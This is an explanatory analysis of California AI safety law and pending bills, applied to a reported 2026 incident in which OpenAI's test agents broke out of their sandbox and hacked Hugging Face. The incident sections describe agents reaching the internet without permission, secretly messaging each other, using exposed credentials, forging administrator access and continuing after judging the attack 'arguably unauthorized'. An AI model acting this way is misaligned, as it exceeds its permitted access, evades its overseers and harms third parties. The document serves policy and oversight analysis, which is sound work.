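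These limits answer most of the objection if the trigger is narrow. They work less well if officials need only "deem" a system dangerous, because a judge reviewing the order would have no clear standard to apply. Under any version, officials could still pressure companies informally, though companies already face such pressure from officials who hold other powers over them.

Bullock had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by its discussion of how shutdown authorities should work. His initial skepticism gives his view some weight, though he praised the report as a whole.

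### What the report adds to SB 1047 and what it leaves out

| | SB 1047 | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own protocols and take reasonable care | State sets a minimum |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Licensed verifiers through training, development and deployment |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it and decides when | Developer must demonstrate it; state can order it |
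| AI that builds AI | No cap | State can set a cap |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No equivalent ban |
| Liability for harm | Fines linked to computing costs; state can sue for damages | No equivalent proposal |

The report's recommendations would give the state much more control than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. That bill relied mostly on developers' own judgment and the courts. Under the recommendations, officials could set the standards, license the people who check compliance and order a shutdown.

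The report does not recommend reviving SB 1047's ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. State standards could serve part of the same purpose, for example by forbidding release until a model had passed certain tests. However, they would apply only to dangers that officials had foreseen. The bill's ban was vague, but it would have covered a new kind of danger as soon as a developer had reason to recognize it, without a new regulation.

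The report also leaves out the bill's liability provisions, including its uncapped damages. A developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. Existing negligence law still provides some of that incentive. Mandatory verification might weaken that incentive slightly, because a developer could cite a good audit in its defense, as SB 813 allows.

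This omission may make the proposals easier to pass, since companies would have a strong reason to fight unlimited damages. It also makes the plan depend heavily on the competence of the agencies running it. The report offers no new remedy to people who are harmed if GovOps writes poor standards or Cal OES misses an emergency.

### The bills of December 2026

The Legislature returned on 7 December 2026, and members introduced bills that day. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act deals with the pace of development. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that large frontier developers would have to publish monthly figures on how they divided their computing between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures.

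The bill would also cap the share of computing power that companies devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train other models. Cal OES would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A day later, the same outlet described the limits as conditional. In that version, Cal OES would intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' control of their systems, and companies would face no limits until then.

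A weakness of capping the share of computing used for self-improvement is that the amount allowed grows as a company adds chips. Under a 20 percent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for self-improvement. If it doubled its total to 200,000, it could use 40,000. Cal OES would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount steady, and a company that was expanding quickly could add a lot of computing for self-improvement between quarterly reviews.

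Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he did not name them. He also said the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided. The bill's sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, the Secure AI Project and Encode. Encode, then called Encode Justice, also sponsored SB 1047. Bonta's support could help in the Legislature because he enforces SB 53 and has sued OpenAI over its security.

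Senator Jerry McNerney introduced two bills. One goes further than Becker's cap and would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. The other would require continuous oversight by the outside evaluators that SB 813 created. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would also create safety standards and ensure that companies had emergency shutdown plans. Those plans are the developer's part of the November proposal, but the state's authority to order a shutdown would need a separate provision.

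### When the proposals could become law

Newsom will almost certainly leave office before he can sign any of these bills. Under the state constitution, neither house can act on a new bill in a regular session until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of the members agree to waive the rule. For a bill introduced on 7 December, that day is 7 January 2027, three days after Newsom's term ends.

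Xavier Becerra will therefore make the decision. In his statement on the report, he said that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, and that this "begins to change in January". He promised standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown authority, because companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He did not list a limit on self-improving AI, the subject of Becker's bill and one of McNerney's bills, but he may support one, as he also said he would go further where the evidence justified it.

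An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency measure can take effect immediately, but it needs two thirds of each house, which SB 1047 did not reach in the Assembly. Wolffe reported that a law from a special session could take effect immediately, but under the constitution such laws usually take effect on the 91st day after the session adjourns. That would still save most of a year if the session were short.

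If a law passed, parts of it could not take effect until GovOps had written the standards and licensed enough verifiers. Its criteria for verification organizations are not due until May 2027. Incident reporting and the shutdown power could start earlier because neither depends on verifiers.

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's 2025 expert group, said the company was encouraged that the report moved the discussion forward on issues such as independent evaluation. This does not amount to endorsing state-ordered shutdowns or a cap on research. Companies also supported the general aim of SB 1047 but then disagreed with its drafters about the details.

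Congress and Trump could make much of this work irrelevant. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Newsom again asked Congress and Trump to treat California's framework as at least a floor. A federal floor would let California keep stricter rules, including a shutdown power, while a ceiling would override any state rule that went beyond the federal one. Bonta said he was "not holding [his] breath" for Congress to pass a law like Becker's, but Congress could block state laws without passing strong rules of its own.

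Developers could also challenge a state law without help from Congress, by arguing that a shutdown order would regulate business in other states because it would cut off users across the country. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling upholding a California pork law that mainly affected farms elsewhere helps the state's case, but a nationwide shutdown would be a more drastic intrusion. The state's position would be weakest if federal agencies were using the model, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations.

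## How the bill, the law and the order apply to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. If SB 1047 had been in force, OpenAI would have had safety duties starting before it trained the model mainly responsible for the attack, and would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the law in force at the time, it probably did not have to report the attack. Newsom's order came two months later and placed no duty on OpenAI.

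### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a hacking test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company had reduced the model's safeguards for the test and relied on an isolated environment, called a sandbox, to keep the agents off the internet.

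Agents that were stuck on the hardest tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, although OpenAI had set them to work separately. They first got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, but found nothing useful. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. Over the next two days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

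Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One agent's written reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but the agent carried on to finish its task. Many agents already had the correct answers, but their reasoning wrongly assumed that the grading also checked how they had found them. The attack did not improve their scores.

The state later said the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). The agents reached five customer data sets, which seemed related to test material, as well as internal credentials, a database and some source code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public data set. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to the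 software it shipped, and no deaths or injuries were reported.

Between 13 and 19 July, the agents went on to break further into OpenAI's own internal networks and gain full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### When the companies noticed

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. He also praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging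 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack, but all three agree that it did not notice until the attack was over. The company says its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, that its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI was unaware of the escape until Hugging Face published its post. The state says in its lawsuit that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the problem from Hugging Face.

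OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, and also saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, closed some of the weaknesses, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The leaders handling the investigation did not know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

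### Whether the model was covered

| | SB 1047, if it had been law | SB 53 | The 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the model covered? | Probably | Probably | Sets no rules for models |
| What did OpenAI owe beforehand? | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, a protocol it had to follow, other reasonable precautions, a yearly audit | A published framework it had to follow | Nothing |
| Was the attack reportable? | Probably, within 72 hours | Probably not; the deadline would have been 15 days | No change |
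| Could the state order a stop? | Only through a court | The act gives no such power | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of training compute | $1 million | None |

OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison does not establish how many operations its training took. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok-3, released in February 2025, took more than four times the threshold of 10^26 operations. A large model that a leading developer trained in 2026 very likely passed the threshold too.

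SB 1047's cost condition would probably not have excluded OpenAI's research model. At the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, a training run the size of Grok-3's costs more than $100 million at any price above about 31 cents per chip-hour. If OpenAI had built the research model by training an existing covered model further, the result would in most cases have been a derivative, and otherwise a new covered model. The bill's main duties also covered derivatives under the developer's control.

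SB 53 uses the same number of operations, and OpenAI's revenue is far above the level at which the act's heavier duties apply.

Newsom's order, signed on 18 September, did not change OpenAI's legal duties. They would have been the same if the agents had attacked Hugging Face the next day instead of in July.

### What OpenAI owed before the attack

SB 1047's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have been hard to apply to the attack. The ban exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation", and a hacking test is an evaluation. The state could have argued that it was unreasonable to run this one with reduced safeguards in a sandbox that agents had already escaped. OpenAI could have replied that a test with full safeguards would not show what the model could do. The state's argument would have been stronger for the tests OpenAI resumed after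 the July outage, because by then the company had found and fixed a security breach.

The duties that started before training had no exception for evaluations, but the cybersecurity duty fits the incident poorly because it was about protecting the model from other people, and in July the model was the threat. A more general clause in the bill fits better. It required reasonable care to put in place "other appropriate measures" to prevent models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and a secure sandbox for testing hacking skills is plausibly such a measure. To prove a violation, though, the Attorney General would have had to link the weak sandbox to an unreasonable risk of something as serious as $500 million of damage, and the break-in at Hugging Face was far less serious than that.

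The safety and security protocol might have been easier to enforce. Its testing procedure had to allow for the removal of safeguards, so OpenAI would have had to explain in writing, before training, how it assessed a model with reduced safeguards. If OpenAI had broken a promise to use a particular kind of sandbox or constant monitoring, the Attorney General could have relied on that without proving that the precautions were unreasonable.

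The same argument is weaker under SB 53. OpenAI had to follow its own published framework, but the act does not require a sandbox or specify how secure one should be. OpenAI also did not have to publish a transparency report on the research model, because it never released the model. The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". SB 1047 would have made such care a legal duty, at least for critical harms, but SB 53 does not.

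### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The attack fits two of SB 1047's four kinds of safety incident: a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to solve hacking tasks inside a sandbox, and the company wrote that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

To be reportable, the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. The attack probably qualified, though a court might have disagreed. For several days, unsupervised agents held working credentials for a platform that many other developers use, and they could have done far more damage than they did. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" would also have made it awkward to deny that the risk was serious. OpenAI could still have argued that the damage was small and that the attack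 revealed an existing danger without adding to it.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face on 19 or 20 July, so SB 1047 would have required it to report the attack by 22 or 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. The bill would therefore have made little difference to how quickly the state heard about it, unless OpenAI knew earlier than it says.

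The bill might have mattered more for the earlier events. If OpenAI had reported the unauthorized internet access within 72 hours of the team noticing it in late May, the state would have known of the problem about six weeks before the attack. A report on the outage and the security investigation that began on 5 July would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents regained internet access. But an agent leaving messages on an internal service does not obviously raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could have decided in good faith that neither event met the bill's threshold.

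The attack clearly did not fit three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, because no injuries were reported and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services, which was arguably a deception aimed at the company's controls. The exception for tests designed to bring out deception probably would not have applied, because this test measured hacking. Still, the state did not think the attack met the reporting threshold, according to Pho's article on the incident. Even if the attack had met it, OpenAI would have had until early August to file a confidential report, about two weeks after it told the public. GovOps has since proposed a 48-hour deadline, but that would not have required an earlier report unless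 the Legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Whether anyone could have ordered a stop

No official could have stopped the attack under any of these measures. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a judge for an order, but the attack on Hugging Face was over before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Even a state power to order an immediate shutdown would not have helped, because officials would not have known which company to give the order to.

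OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it knew about them. It began halting the tests on 19 July, later isolated the research model's weights, and delayed some training of other models. The shutdown capability that SB 1047 required would therefore have added little by itself, and OpenAI lacked a reason to use it in May or early July.

The bill's protocol could have supplied one, because it had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown. Suppose OpenAI had promised to shut down any model whose agents reached the internet without permission. It would have had to stop the research model in late May, if the team that saw the problem had told the people in charge. OpenAI would have lost research time, but no one's service would have been interrupted, since the model had no outside customers. But OpenAI would have written the conditions itself and could have chosen ones that these early events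 did not meet.

### What penalties were possible

The intrusion at Hugging Face probably did enough harm to allow SB 1047's largest fines, but the Attorney General would have had to prove that a violation caused it. An inadequate sandbox could have caused the attack. OpenAI probably would not have been fined for reporting the incident late, because a late report could not have caused it.

At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the computing for a training run the size of Grok-3's would cost about $640 million, and the fine for a first violation could reach about $64 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, but Hugging Face could have sued only under other laws.

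Under SB 53, the state could seek up to $1 million for each breach of OpenAI's own framework, but nothing for the attack itself.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The two laws cited in its caption are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of all kinds.

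One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty for 80 of them would be at most $200,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, the state can base a claim on the breach of another statute, possibly SB 53.

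The other is the law of public nuisance, under which officials can ask a court to end a condition that endangers the community. Bonta argues that the way OpenAI develops models puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The state will have to persuade the court that the danger extends to the general public, although one company suffered most of the known damage in July. It cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that held health information.

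Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. His reply does not show that the safeguards were adequate in July, but other developers' practices are relevant to whether OpenAI acted reasonably, and SB 1047 would have directed courts to compare them with OpenAI's.

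According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned the number by investigating, because SB 53 does not require developers to report most losses of control.

Attorney General Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Boone quotes Pusateri as saying that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office. Under SB 1047, Bonta could have asked for OpenAI's full safety protocol and its latest audit report without suing, and he could have compared what the company did with specific promises. He could still have brought the present suit, because the bill left other laws in place.

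### Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack

No one can know what SB 1047 would have looked like by July 2026 if Newsom had signed it. The Legislature might have amended it, and developers might have persuaded a court to block parts of it. Congress might have overridden it, and under its own terms the bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it. OpenAI might also have organized its testing differently to comply, so the same agents might never have run in the same sandbox.

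SB 1047 might not have stopped the attack even if it had been fully enforced. OpenAI already had internal policies on testing, which Bonta alleges it did not follow. Some staff noticed the agents' behavior in May, but their observations did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, and a legal duty to write a protocol would not have ensured that they did.

SB 1047's first yearly audits would have been due in 2026, so an auditor might have examined OpenAI's sandbox or its internal reporting before July, though the bill did not require the audit by then. The bill would also have protected any employee, whatever their job, who had good reason to see a catastrophic danger in the events of May and reported it to the Attorney General. SB 53's protection is narrower and may not cover the engineers who maintain a shared internal service.
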